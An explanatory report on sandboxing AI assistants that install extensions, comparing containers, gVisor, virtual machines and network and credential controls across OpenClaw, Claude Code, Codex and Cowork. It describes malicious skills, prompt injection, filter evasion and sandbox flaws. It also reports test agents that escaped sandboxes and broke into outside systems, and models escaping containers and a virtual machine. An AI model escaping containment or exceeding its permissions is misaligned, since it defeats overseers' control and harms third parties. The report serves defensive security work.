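# Sandboxing AI assistants that install and run their own extensions

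## What an assistant installs and what a sandbox encloses

An AI assistant is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands, read and write files, and use online services. Many assistants can also gain abilities after setup by downloading instructions or code published by others, or by writing new code themselves. Anything that changes what an assistant can do in this way is an extension. Users seldom read extensions before using them, and some are harmful, so people who run assistants may put part of the work inside a sandbox, which is an enforced boundary that limits the files, processes, networks and devices a program can use. The machine and the software outside the boundary are the host.

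OpenClaw, an assistant that people run on their own computers and message through ordinary chat apps, illustrates most of the difficulties. It has a public registry of extensions called ClawHub, and its developers have documented in some detail what its sandbox does not cover.

### The loop and where its parts run

A language model by itself only produces text. Ordinary software lets it act by running it in a loop. The model produces a request, such as a command to list the files in a folder, and the software carries it out and adds the result to the conversation. The model then receives the longer conversation and produces its next request, until it produces an answer for the user instead. In *SoK*, a survey of assistant skills, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) write the record up to step t as H = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁), where each o is an observation and each a is an action. The user's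 request, an extension's instructions and the words on a scanned page all reach the model as text. This makes prompt injection possible, where text in material the assistant reads can steer it into acting against its user's wishes.

In OpenClaw, a background program called the Gateway runs the loop. According to OpenClaw's *Agent loop*, the Gateway takes in a message, assembles the context, calls the model, runs the tools, sends the reply and saves the session. By default, a run can last up to 48 hours, enough time for many steps that nobody watches.

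The model usually runs on its provider's servers. The Gateway runs on a machine the user controls and, as OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* explains, holds the chat connections, the configuration and the credentials. (A credential is a password, key or token that lets its holder act on an account.) Commands run in separate processes, which may be on the Gateway's machine, in a sandbox or on another computer the user has paired with the Gateway. The user's mail and bank accounts are on other companies' servers, but anyone with the right credential can generally use them from anywhere. Protecting the accounts therefore largely means protecting a few files and a few running programs on one machine.

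By default, OpenClaw leaves its sandbox off and runs commands on the Gateway's machine without asking for approval. It is stricter with outsiders. On a regular installation, according to OpenClaw's *Security*, the Gateway accepts connections only from its own machine, and most chat channels answer an unknown sender with a pairing code. These defaults make it hard for a stranger to give the assistant orders, but they don't protect against code that the assistant has fetched for its own user.

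Code that an assistant installs normally inherits the permissions of the account that starts it. On a personal computer, that usually means it can read every document the owner can open. This can include the assistant's own records. Any process with access to the files can read OpenClaw's session transcripts, and OpenClaw's *Secrets and storage* warns that these may include secrets the user once pasted into a chat. OpenClaw lets users replace a key in a configuration file with a reference to a key stored elsewhere, but its developers note that the assistant can still open any plaintext copy left in a file it can read.

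### Skills, plugins, MCP servers, packages and self-written tools

Extensions differ in what runs, which process runs it and whose permissions it has.

| Extension | What runs | Which process runs it | With whose permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill: a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, for one kind of task | Commands in the instructions, and the scripts | The assistant's command tool, after the model has read the text | Those of the account running the command tool, or less inside a sandbox |
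| Plugin: code that loads into the assistant's own software | The plugin's code | The Gateway itself | Those of the Gateway |
| MCP server: a separate program that offers tools through the Model Context Protocol | The server program | Its own process, on the user's machine or on someone else's | Locally, those of the account that starts it; remotely, those of its operator, plus any access the user grants |
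| Package: a published software library or program | Installation scripts, then the package's code | The installer, then any program that loads the package | Those of the account running each |
| Self-written tool: a script or skill that the assistant composes | Whatever the assistant wrote | Usually the command tool | The same as for a skill |

The skill is the least familiar of these because its main part is prose. Its core is a file named SKILL.md, which contains a name, a description and instructions. Agent Skills, the site that publishes the format, describes three stages of loading. At startup the assistant reads only the names and descriptions. When a task seems to match one, it reads the full instructions, and then it follows them, running any scripts in the folder as needed. So the assistant first selects a skill based on the name and description that the skill's author wrote.

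Jiang and colleagues define a skill more formally as S = (C, π, T, R). C is the condition under which the skill applies. The policy π maps observations and history to actions or to calls to other skills. T tests whether the skill has finished, and R is its interface, which consists of a name, inputs and outputs. A tool is a single operation with a fixed interface, such as writing a file. The difference matters for permissions because a user can approve reading files and approve sending mail, each for good reason, and a skill can then combine the two into something the user would not have approved.

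A skill can do harm through its instructions even if it contains no malicious code. In *From magic to malware*, Meller (2026) described a Twitter skill, then the most downloaded on ClawHub, whose overview called for a "required dependency". The installation links led through several stages to a program that VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, flagged as an information stealer for macOS. Meller was writing for 1Password, which sells credential management, and the remedies he recommends are close to its business, but the finding is concrete. In *Agent Skill Supply Chain Risks*, ramimac points out a related problem with scripts in the skill's folder, which the assistant may run without having seen what they contain.

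OpenClaw's guide to skills tells users to treat third-party skills as untrusted code and to read them before enabling them. Another page of the documentation tells users to treat skill folders as trusted code and to restrict who can modify them. Both pieces of advice are right, because a skill deserves suspicion until the user enables it and then has much the same power as software the user trusts.

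All of this applies beyond OpenClaw. Anthropic developed the skill format and made it an open standard in December 2025. In *Agent Skills*, Willison (2025) called the specification "deliciously tiny" and also heavily under-specified. *The Agent Skills Open Standard* (Vaughan, 2026) reported that by May 2026 the same files worked in the coding assistants Codex CLI, Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor and Kiro, and in at least 28 other tools. A harmful skill can spread just as widely, though what it can do depends on each assistant's permissions.

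Plugins are more dangerous per line of code, at least in OpenClaw. They run inside the Gateway's process, and OpenClaw's *Plugin internals* equates a malicious plugin with arbitrary code execution there. GitLab's *GHSA-ff98-w8hj-qrxf* (2026), a security advisory of 3 March 2026, also describes plugins as trusted code. The sandbox does not enclose plugins even when it is on, because the Gateway stays outside it. OpenClaw offers an allowlist, which blocks any plugin not named on it, but the list matches a plugin's identifier and not its origin. Some bundles made for other assistants carry less risk because OpenClaw currently treats them as content, mostly skills, and does not load their code into the Gateway.

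An MCP server keeps its code in a separate process and offers the assistant a structured set of tools. Depending on the implementation, the user may have to consent to each call, but this control covers only what passes through the protocol. Meller warns that a skill can bypass the protocol by giving the assistant a shell command or a bundled script to run.

Packages are the oldest kind of extension and are often installed because a skill or other extension needs them. A package may run scripts during installation, with the permissions of whoever installs it, before any program uses it. Installation fails in OpenClaw's default container unless the user allows network access, makes the system files writable and lets the installer run as the administrator, which removes three of the container's main limits. The user can instead build the packages into the sandbox's image (the template for its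 files) beforehand.

An assistant with a command tool can write its own tools as scripts and run them immediately. Keeping the result for later takes a little more work. OpenClaw has an experimental plugin, Skill Workshop, that turns procedures from earlier work into new skills. The version described in OpenClaw's skills guide is off by default and can hold each new skill for the user's approval.

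In this report, an extension is unverified if nobody the user trusts has checked its author, contents and behaviour. It is malicious if its author built it to do harm, and vulnerable if it has a flaw that someone else could use to do harm. Most unverified extensions may be neither malicious nor dangerously flawed, but the user has no grounds for saying so.

### What the boundary limits

Unlike an instruction, a sandbox enforces its limits. Telling the model to leave the tax folder alone works only if the model complies, but if the sandbox does not contain the folder, no program inside can open it, whatever the model does.

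OpenClaw's usual sandbox is a container, which shares the host's operating-system kernel, the core software that controls the hardware. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and a layer called a hypervisor separates it from the host. The default container has no network connection and read-only system files, and its programs run as an ordinary user without the special privileges that Linux can grant. According to OpenClaw's *Sandboxing*, tools use a separate working folder unless the user gives them access to the real one, and they can't use the host's graphics processors unless the user exposes them.

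OpenClaw's sandbox covers tool execution and, optionally, a browser. The Gateway, which relays the assistant's messages and holds its credentials, remains on the host. So does any tool the user has marked as "elevated", a setting for running commands outside the sandbox. If a skill needs a secret key, OpenClaw's skill settings put the key into the host process for that turn, and the user must pass it to the container separately.

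How much that matters depends on what the user wants the sandbox for. Accidents are the easiest case. A buggy script may overwrite the wrong folder, but it isn't designed to escape the sandbox, and a read-only copy of the data prevents most of the damage.

Whoever writes malicious code has thought about the sandbox in advance. The code will look for credentials, a network connection to send them over, and perhaps a flaw in the sandbox itself. A single careless gap can defeat the other protections, so what the code can reach from inside the sandbox matters as much as how hard the sandbox is to escape.

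The hardest aim is to contain an assistant that itself acts in unwanted ways, whether because of prompt injection or the model's own behaviour. Such an assistant can try one approach after another, and it already has legitimate permissions. If the Gateway lets it send mail, it can send mail it shouldn't without escaping the sandbox, so a container around its commands does not prevent this. Limits on the tools themselves or a person who approves each message might help prevent it.

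OpenClaw's developers describe its sandbox only as a way to reduce damage. They assume one trusted operator, or a team whose members trust each other, and say explicitly that OpenClaw is not a barrier between hostile users who share one Gateway.

### A folder of scanned invoices

Suppose a user asks the assistant to turn a folder of scanned invoices into a spreadsheet, with a row for each invoice giving the supplier, date, amount and account to pay. Scans are pictures, so something has to recognise the characters.

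The assistant could use a built-in reader and a well-known library that writes spreadsheets. It could install a popular but unverified registry skill described as doing exactly this job. Or it could write its own script. All three options involve extensions, since the library is a package and the script is a self-written tool. They differ in who wrote the code and how many people have had reason to look at it.

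The invoices contain names, prices and account numbers. The same machine holds the login for the user's email, which the assistant may use to collect invoices as they arrive, and the browser has saved the user's bank credentials. Meller lists browser sessions, saved passwords and developer keys among the things an information stealer takes. The email login may be the worst loss, because many services send password resets to that email account.

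Under OpenClaw's defaults, the skill's commands and the assistant's script would both run on the host. They may still run there with the sandbox on, because one of its modes covers group and channel conversations but not the user's main conversation, where most people would ask for a spreadsheet. Sandboxing every conversation creates another problem, because the default image includes Python but no character-recognition software, and there is no network access to download any.

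A skill can cause harm without escaping the sandbox. If it replaced one supplier's account number with another's in the finished spreadsheet, the user would pay the wrong account. The invoices can also contain prompt injections, since other people wrote them.

The user, or whoever administers the machine, first has to choose how strongly to isolate installed code, then limit what that code can still reach. Next, they have to consider how often extensions of that kind prove harmful and what a check before installation can find. They need to do all this before they have a basis for choosing between the reader, the skill and the script. After that, code that the assistant writes or changes for itself needs separate handling. The last steps are to test the sandbox, monitor what runs in it and remove any extension that has become harmful.

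## Choosing how strongly to isolate installed code

A program can open a file or a network connection only by making a system call, which is a request to the operating-system kernel. Linux has more than 300 kinds of system call. A sandbox checks these requests somewhere along their route. Sandboxing options differ in which software does the checking and in how much of the host the isolated code can still send requests to. Exposing less of the host is safer, because a flaw in anything that receives those requests could let the code escape.

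The table lists the usual options from weakest to strongest, assuming that somebody has set each one up properly.

| Option | What enforces the boundary | What the code still shares with the host | Cost | Whom it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system restrictions on a process | The host's kernel, following rules for that process | The kernel, the installed programs and usually most readable files | Almost no delay, but some tools fail | Developers working on their own files with their own tools |
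| Container | The host's kernel, which gives the container its own view of files, processes and network | The kernel, plus any folders the user attaches | A short start; somebody has to build and update the image | People who want a clean environment for code they mostly trust |
| Container with a user-space kernel (gVisor) | A separate program that answers most system calls | A much smaller part of the kernel, plus attached folders | Slower file and network operations; some programs don't run | Services that run strangers' code on Linux servers |
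| Small virtual machine (Firecracker, Docker Sandboxes) | A hypervisor, helped by the processor | The hypervisor and the hardware, plus attached folders | Boot time, reserved memory, harder access to files and devices | People running unverified code on a machine with valuable data |
| Separate machine or cloud session | The gap between the machines, plus the provider's own isolation | The connection, and whatever files and credentials the user sends | Rent or hardware, copying files, trust in the provider | People with a spare machine, or with data they can upload |

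Which isolation method protects more also depends on which files the installed code can reach. A virtual machine with the user's whole home folder attached may protect less than a container that holds copies of a few files.

### Restrictions on one process

The lightest option runs the code on the host and has the host's kernel block some of its requests. macOS has a built-in framework for this called Seatbelt. On Linux, assistants commonly use bubblewrap, which starts a program with a restricted view of the system, along with seccomp, a kernel feature that blocks chosen system calls. Every process that a restricted command starts inherits the limits, so an installation script can't escape them by launching another program.

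This kind of sandbox doesn't need to boot anything, and the user's files and tools stay where they were. Two coding assistants, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, offer it on developers' computers. Anthropic added it to Claude Code after users began paying less attention to permission requests. *How we contain Claude across products* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approved about 93% of these requests and that the sandbox cut the number of requests by 84%. Those figures measure convenience, not how often the sandbox stops an attack, although users who see fewer requests may read the remaining ones more carefully.

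This kind of sandbox starts with all of the user's access and removes some of it. In the usual setup, a command can write only to the working folder and a few temporary ones, but it can read much of the disk. A stranger's script could read the user's tax returns, even if it couldn't send them anywhere.

OpenAI found Windows harder to sandbox. In *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, David Wiesen, the engineer who worked on it, explains the options the company rejected. Wiesen considers the disposable virtual machine built into Windows much stronger isolation, but home editions don't include it, and Codex has to work on the user's real files with the user's real tools. AppContainer, another built-in sandbox, didn't suit a coding assistant because it is meant for applications whose needs are known in advance.

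OpenAI's first prototype allowed a write only if both the user and an identity that existed only for the sandbox had permission to write to the file. This worked for files, but for the network, the prototype could only change settings so that ordinary programs would fail to connect. A program that ignored those settings could still connect. The network restrictions would probably have passed a casual test with common tools, but they would have done little against code written to get past them. The current version runs commands under a separate Windows account whose connections the firewall blocks, and it needs administrator rights during setup.

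The ongoing drawback is that some programs don't work under the restrictions. Anthropic's guide to Claude Code's sandbox lists Docker and most database drivers among them. The user can exempt a command, but it then runs with the user's full access.

### Containers

A container starts with almost nothing, and the user adds what the job needs. A kernel feature called namespaces gives programs in the container their own view of files, processes and network connections, so a folder doesn't appear unless someone attaches it. Bubblewrap also uses namespaces, so the two options differ more in what they start with than in how they isolate programs.

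Containers start fast and behave the same way each time, but the code inside them sends its system calls to the host's kernel. MITRE's guidance for device designers notes that containers have less overhead than virtual machines but generally isolate code less strongly, because a kernel typically exposes more to attack than a hypervisor. According to *PCI Kubernetes Section9 Runtime Security* (raesene, 2022), a set of notes on guidance for the payment-card industry, Microsoft does not regard process-based Windows containers as a security barrier. The payment-card guidance suggests considering hypervisor-level isolation or a dedicated security sandbox for high-risk work.

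Docker is the most widely used container software. On a Mac or a Windows PC, its desktop version runs Linux containers inside a virtual machine because they need a Linux kernel. The containers share the virtual machine's kernel rather than the user's own, which improves isolation somewhat. But the virtual machine exists mainly for compatibility, and it can usually access the user's folders so that containers can work on them.

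*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, found that AI models often escaped from containers that had known weaknesses planted in them. Within months, one model, Claude Mythos Preview, had succeeded at least once on every task. The benchmark did not measure how often models escape from a patched, well-configured system, and it did not cover escapes from a hypervisor. The researchers recommend careful configuration and timely updates.

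According to Marchand and colleagues, guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises on computer security, is that the kernel's isolation of an ordinary container is generally not a strong boundary on its own. The NCSC recommends at least a hypervisor, with a container inside it to remove network access and other privileges the job doesn't need. Part of this advice comes from container guidance published on 2 February 2024 for businesses, particularly those using the cloud (LexisNexis, 2024).

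The case for following it is, if anything, stronger with assistants. Someone attacking a company's website has to break into the web application before the container around it matters. An extension's author can skip that step, because the user has installed the code and the assistant deliberately runs it inside the container.

### A second kernel in front of the first

gVisor, which Google developed, is a program that stands in for the kernel. It runs in user space, the part of the system where ordinary applications run, and answers most of the container's system calls itself. It passes only a limited set of requests on to the host's kernel. An attacker would normally need a flaw in gVisor and then a second flaw in the kernel, using only the calls that gVisor itself may make.

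Each intercepted call takes extra time, so a program that opens thousands of small files slows down noticeably, while one that mostly calculates, such as character recognition on a page already in memory, slows down only a little. gVisor also doesn't reproduce every feature of Linux, so some software fails. But it can run without hardware support for virtualisation, which makes it practical on rented servers that are themselves virtual machines.

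Anthropic uses gVisor when Claude runs code for users of the claude.ai website. The code runs on isolated servers, in a container whose files last for one session, and can't access the user's disk. This setup therefore mainly protects Anthropic's infrastructure and isolates its customers from one another. Marchand and colleagues describe gVisor and Firecracker as typical of the largest providers, whereas much open-source and local software relies on ordinary Docker containers. OpenClaw is in the second group and doesn't list gVisor among its sandbox types, so a user who wants gVisor would have to set it up underneath the container software.

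### Virtual machines

System calls from code in a virtual machine go only to the machine's own kernel, called the guest kernel. The hypervisor underneath divides up memory and processor time and imitates a few devices, such as a disk and a network card. An attacker who takes over the guest kernel still has to get through the hypervisor or find something useful that the user attached to the virtual machine.

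An ordinary virtual machine imitates most of a computer. Firecracker, which Amazon developed for its cloud services, leaves out nearly all the imitated devices, so its virtual machines start quickly and use little memory. It needs a Linux machine with hardware virtualisation, and few people will want to set it up at home. Docker Sandboxes is free and offers similar small virtual machines for desktop computers. Anthropic's comparison of ways to isolate Claude Code ranks a dedicated virtual machine as the strongest separation and suggests it where a security policy requires a separate kernel.

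Anthropic also chose a virtual machine for Claude Cowork, its assistant for office work. The company reasoned that developers can usually judge a shell command when the assistant asks for approval, but many office workers can't and shouldn't have to. The virtual machine has its own Linux kernel and can access only the folder the user selects and a configuration folder. The user's credentials stay in the host's keychain.

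Besides taking time to boot, a virtual machine could leave a company less likely to notice that something had gone wrong, even though it contains code better. Companies that evaluated Cowork found that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine, because from outside it looks like a single process. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

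According to Anthropic, hypervisors, gVisor and seccomp have been dependable across its products, and the part that failed was a network filter it had built itself. Anthropic is judging its own work and can count only the failures it knows about, but the pattern is plausible because outsiders have attacked the widely used components for much longer. Virtual machines still need patching. *AI agent escapes VM sandbox via Linux zero-day vulnerability* (SC Media UK, July 2026), citing TechRadar, reported that researchers at Accomplish AI had got Claude Cowork out of its local virtual machine on a Mac through a Linux flaw that the kernel's developers had fixed in mid-June.

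### Another machine

Moving the code to a different computer removes the shared hardware, leaving only the connection between the two machines and anything the user sends across it.

OpenClaw can run commands on any machine it can log in to over SSH. It copies the working folder there once, then works on the copy without bringing changes back. If the user later corrects a file on their own machine, the remote machine keeps using the old version until the user recreates the sandbox. OpenClaw's container settings, including the one that removes the network, don't apply on the remote machine. An old laptop still logged in to the user's accounts would therefore be a poor choice, and a freshly installed one is much better.

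OpenClaw's "cloud workers" are more elaborate. Each runs a session's coding work on a throwaway machine that has no permanent keys. The Gateway issues credentials that expire after ten minutes and relays the worker's requests to the model.

Commercial cloud sessions save the user from building any of this. Claude Code's sessions run in virtual machines that Anthropic manages, and Codex's run in containers that OpenAI manages. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, a setup phase first installs the required packages with network access. OpenAI then removes any secrets, and the assistant works offline unless the user has allowed internet access. The same order makes sense on a home machine, because many packages need the network to install but not to run.

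In a cloud session, the provider holds the files. Users who object to this may prefer a local sandbox, but Anthropic points out that prompts and the files Claude reads go to the model's provider with or without a sandbox.

### Which parts go inside

The user also has to decide how much of the assistant to sandbox. The options range from only the commands it runs to the whole assistant, including its loop, plugins and connections to other services.

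OpenClaw's sandbox is close to the first extreme. It is optional, and its default container is a sensible starting point, with no network, read-only system files and no special privileges. But the Gateway and its plugins stay on the host whichever type of sandbox the user picks. This includes the plugin that supports OpenShell, one of the remote sandboxes OpenClaw can use. Moving OpenClaw's commands from a container to a virtual machine therefore does not protect against a malicious plugin.

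According to OpenClaw's description of its trust boundary, the Gateway rejects individual calls to run on the host while a sandbox is active, and a call to run in a sandbox fails if none exists. Failing is safer than running the command outside the sandbox without warning. Isolation between conversations is weaker by default, because each assistant uses one container for all its sandboxed conversations. A file left by a skill in one task may therefore still be there for the next. A setting gives each conversation its own container.

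Docker (2026) describes the other extreme, in a post on running all of OpenClaw, including the Gateway, inside one of its small virtual machines. A malicious plugin would then be inside the virtual machine, but so would the Gateway's credentials. Docker keeps model providers' keys on the host, where a proxy adds them to outgoing requests. The Gateway may also hold logins for chat and mail, and each of those would need similar treatment or would have to stay out of the virtual machine. Docker is promoting its own product, and the post gives instructions but doesn't test the boundary.

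OpenAI similarly warns that when Codex runs in a development container with Codex's own sandbox switched off, a malicious project could take anything in the container, including Codex's credentials. OpenAI recommends this setup only for code the user trusts.

Putting a second boundary inside the first helps with this. The outer one holds the whole assistant, and the inner one separates commands from the assistant's credentials. However, this setup is easy to build badly. OpenClaw normally creates its containers through the Docker software on the same machine, and a program that can control that software effectively controls the machine. If the user puts the Gateway in an ordinary container and lets it control the host's Docker, the outer boundary provides little protection. Docker's small virtual machines avoid the problem because each has its own copy of the Docker software.

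In the first version of Anthropic's Cowork, the loop that calls the model ran inside the virtual machine with everything else. No program outside could grant an exception to the isolation, so neither a prompt injection nor a tired user could cause one. But when the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork didn't work at all. Anthropic then moved the loop to the host, so the assistant can still reply and help diagnose the fault, but kept running code inside the virtual machine. Anthropic considers the loss of security minimal.

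Anthropic also moved local MCP servers out of the virtual machine. Inside it, they were harder to audit and broke when the virtual machine changed, and some needed a database or another program on the host anyway. Anthropic now treats them like any other software that a user decides to install. This is defensible, but it leaves an entire kind of extension outside Cowork's strong boundary, so the virtual machine doesn't protect a user who installs an unverified local MCP server.

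### Claude Code and Codex compared

The two coding assistants use much the same operating-system features, but they put the sandbox boundary in different places and enable it at different times.

OpenAI's Codex runs commands in a sandbox by default. These commands have no network access, can write only in the workspace, and need approval to go beyond those limits. Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user turns it on. Without it, the main protection is either a request for approval or an automatic classifier that judges each action instead.

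When both sandboxes are on, Claude Code's covers less than Codex's. It covers shell commands and the processes they start. Claude Code's own file tools follow separate permission rules, so the file-reading tool may still be able to open a folder that the sandbox hides from commands. Local MCP servers, hooks (commands that run automatically at certain points) and the background monitors that plugins can add all run outside the sandbox with the user's full access. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, the limits on Codex apply to its built-in file operations as well as to the commands it starts.

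For MCP servers, OpenAI describes a different kind of control, which always requires approval for calls to tools labeled as destructive. This helps against accidents but is weak against malice, because the author of a malicious server would be unlikely to label its tools as destructive.

The assistants also differ in when they run commands outside the sandbox. If Claude Code can't start its sandbox, for example because a package is missing, it runs commands without one by default. When a command fails inside the sandbox, the model may ask to retry it outside. The user normally has to approve, but a rule that already allows the command also allows the unsandboxed retry. One setting makes Claude Code refuse to start without the sandbox, and another forbids the retries. Anyone relying on the sandbox to contain installed code should use both. Codex, under its usual settings, asks before leaving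 its sandbox. Its sandbox also has a Windows version, while Claude Code's works on Windows only inside Microsoft's Linux subsystem.

In both products, sandboxed commands can't write to some folders inside the workspace. For example, Claude Code protects its skills folder so that a command can't plant a skill that the assistant would load later.

Anthropic states that its sandbox reduces risk but isn't a complete isolation boundary, and that the shell sandbox alone isn't enough for fully unattended work. Its remedy is to run the entire Claude Code process in a container, a virtual machine or the sandbox runtime, a wrapper that applies the same operating-system restrictions to the whole program. The runtime is still a research preview.

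Nearly all of this information comes from the sandboxes' makers. Willison (2026) complained that companies rarely document sandbox products thoroughly, which makes it hard to know how far to trust the products, but he praised Anthropic's overview as an exception. Even good documentation only describes what a boundary should do, so testing is needed to confirm that it works on a particular machine.

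### A level for the invoices

In the invoice example, the unverified skill should determine how strong the isolation is, because it is the riskiest code that might run. Restrictions on a process are too weak, since the skill's scripts could probably still read most of the disk. An ordinary container would hide the disk, but a single kernel flaw could let code by an unknown author reach a machine with open mail and bank sessions. The NCSC's minimum is a reasonable rule here, so the skill should run in a small virtual machine. Boot time hardly matters for a job that runs once a month.

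The whole assistant should run inside the virtual machine, as a second installation of OpenClaw used only for this task. If the everyday Gateway loaded the skill, the skill's instructions could get the assistant to use the mail login, even if the skill's scripts ran in a virtual machine. The second installation has no mail login, and the user gives it copies of the scans. The everyday assistant can still collect invoices from the mailbox, but it never loads the skill.

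Within the virtual machine, the user should turn on OpenClaw's container for every conversation, with a separate container for each. The user can install the character-recognition software and the spreadsheet library in the container's image beforehand, so the container never needs a network. The second Gateway still needs a connection to its model, unless the model runs locally.

This takes an hour or two to set up, which may be more than the skill is worth to someone with a dozen invoices. A user whose computer can't run a virtual machine could rent a small server with nothing else on it, if they are willing to put their suppliers' account numbers on another company's hardware.

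## Limiting what isolated code can still reach

In the invoice example, a virtual machine keeps the skill's code away from the rest of the user's disk. But the skill still has the invoices, which it needs to do its job, so it could send copies to its author or falsify an account number. Every useful sandbox allows some access, which a harmful extension can misuse.

### The confinement problem and least privilege

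Computer scientists worked on this problem long before AI assistants existed. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how to stop a program from passing information to anyone or anything except the program that called it. Hiding other files from the program doesn't help, because the data at risk is data it was allowed to receive. Lampson used examples to show the problem's scope, then gave conditions that any solution must meet and argued for them informally.

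Isolated code must still be able to return results to its caller, since a program that returns nothing is rarely useful. This is a weak point when the caller is an assistant, because it reads the result as text and may act on it, while an ordinary caller only stores or displays it. Assistants often have access to mail, chat and the web, so they can send whatever an extension returns to other places.

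A shared computer probably can't confine a program perfectly. For instance, one program can signal to another by varying how much processor time it uses, and such channels are slow but hard to close. Someone stealing invoices doesn't need them while an ordinary network connection is open, so it makes sense to deal with the ordinary routes first.

The principle of least privilege helps with those by giving each program only the permissions its task requires, and only while the task lasts. It doesn't solve Lampson's confinement problem, because a program that needs the invoices can still leak them. But a skill that receives only this month's twelve scans can't leak ten years of accounts.

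In most sandboxes, an extension can still reach the assistant (through instructions), the network, the user's credentials, and the files that leave the sandbox when the work is done.

### Instructions to the assistant

A skill made only of text contains no code for the sandbox to confine. The assistant acts on the text with its own tools and logins, and in OpenClaw many of these belong to the Gateway, which is outside the sandbox. Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy, because it has legitimate authority and someone without that authority has found a way to direct it.

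In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) points out that a model can't reliably judge instructions by where they came from. Telling the model to ignore instructions in documents makes it less likely to follow them but doesn't remove the risk, because a model's behaviour varies from run to run and an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly.

Some companies sell filters that are supposed to catch such instructions. Willison is suspicious of claims that a filter catches 95% of attacks. Even if that figure is accurate, an attacker who sends 20 differently worded messages has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting at least one through, assuming each attempt is independent. Real attempts aren't independent, since a filter that catches one wording may also catch similar ones, but an attacker can often buy the same filter and practise on it.

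A more dependable remedy is to give each extension and each task its own permissions. These have to apply to a whole conversation, because once a skill's text enters it, the text can influence every tool the assistant has there, including tools the user connected for another purpose. The user therefore starts a new conversation for the skill, in which the assistant has only the tools the skill's job requires. The software that runs the tools must enforce this limit.

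If a conversation includes s sources of untrusted text and t tools, there are s × t pairings in which text from a source could cause a tool to be misused. Four sources and six tools make 24 pairings. Splitting them evenly between two conversations leaves six pairings in each, or 12 in total, and the user can choose the split so that the worst pairings, such as a registry skill and outgoing mail, never occur.

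Much of a personal assistant's appeal comes from having everything in one place, and this remedy takes some of that away. The remedy also depends on each tool being narrow. Willison's example of a broader tool is an official MCP server for GitHub, a site where developers store code. That one tool could read messages from strangers, open private projects and publish changes, so anyone who connected it had combined all three abilities. With a tool like that, the user has to restrict the login it uses.

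### Network connections

In *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, Tuttle (2026) argues that isolating a program from its host does not limit what the program can do over the network. Code in a virtual machine with an open connection can upload anything it can read, scan the private network around it or attack other people's systems. The argument is correct, though it also suits Tuttle's employer, Vercel, which rents out sandboxes with a network filter. Even these sandboxes have unrestricted internet access unless the user sets a stricter policy.

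The usual remedy is an allowlist of destinations, but how well it protects the user depends on which sites are listed. If anyone can open an account on a listed site, the code can send stolen files to an attacker's account there. Blocking uploads isn't enough because, as Willison points out, any web request can carry data out, even one that only loads an image.

People adding a destination to the list usually consider what data could leave through it. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) recommends also considering whether code could take over the permitted service, because it could then reach anything that service can. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in sandboxes without direct internet access reached the internet through the internal service that supplied their software packages, then broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models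 and data.

OpenAI had already repaired that package service once, after an earlier break-in, but the repair fixed only one weakness and left the service's connections unchanged. Tests resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents regained internet access through a different flaw.

These results may overstate the risk to a home user, because the tests measured the hacking ability of very capable models with safeguards deliberately switched off. In later preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that running the models with the software and instructions of its Codex product could reduce their tendency to break into outside systems to less than 1% of its earlier level. But a malicious extension's author wouldn't supply those instructions, and OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon (*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026).

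OpenAI is limiting the reach of permitted services as well as fixing the particular flaws. It no longer allows high-risk code any direct or indirect internet access, except through a service that provides cached pages for specific kinds of work. Two separate layers of network control, at the sandbox and in the wider system, restrict this code, so if one fails, the other remains in place. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the shared services that such code can contact.

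On a home computer, installing packages before removing the network, as Codex's cloud sessions do, also leaves the extension no package service to attack while it runs. Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026) shows the same order on rented sandboxes. The user permits two named sites during installation, then blocks all web requests without a restart. Installation scripts run while the network is open, so the user should add the invoices only after closing it.

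For jobs that need a network connection the whole time they run, Tuttle recommends allowing one storage folder instead of a whole cloud provider, or one private service while blocking the rest of the private network. At home, that network includes the router, the printer and perhaps a backup drive. Rules based on IP addresses can block those devices. Rules based on domain names suit websites because their IP addresses change often.

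An intermediary is a program outside the sandbox that receives each request and forwards only those that fit its rules. It can be more exact than a list of site names, but how exact depends on encryption. For ordinary permitted connections, Vercel's firewall reads the site's name from the unencrypted opening of the exchange but can't read the data that follows. To check the request itself, the firewall has to decrypt it, which works only if the sandbox trusts a certificate the firewall has created. It can then permit one operation on a site and refuse the others, or pass the request to a program that removes sensitive fields. But the intermediary then handles everything in readable form, so the user has to trust it and keep it patched.

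Network filters are software too, and have their own flaws. In October, Smalley (2026) reported in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* that the security startup AIR had found a flaw in Vercel's filter that could let data reach an unapproved server through an approved one. Vercel had no patch at the time, and AIR had seen no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw. AIR thought the flaw was longstanding. If so, it went unfixed through the two weeks from 18 August when Vercel (2026) offered researchers up to $1 million in total for escapes from its sandbox.

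An earlier mistake was simpler. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), Anthropic's sandbox runtime did not properly enforce its network limits if the user had listed no permitted destinations, a setting that users would expect to block all network access. Anthropic has fixed the bug, but it is a good reason to prefer a sandbox with no network connection over one that relies on a filter to block everything. Where some connection is necessary, two different mechanisms are better than one. The invoice setup already has two, because its container has no network and runs inside a virtual machine that can have a filter.

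### Credentials

Any program in a sandbox can read a key stored there in a file or in the program's settings. Most services accept a key from whoever presents it, so a thief who copies one can keep using it after the sandbox is gone.

The remedy is to keep the key outside and let an intermediary attach it:

1. Code in the sandbox sends a request without the real key.
2. The intermediary checks the destination against those the user has approved for that key.
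3. If the destination is approved, the intermediary adds the key and forwards the request over an encrypted connection.
4. The sandbox receives the service's answer but never the key.

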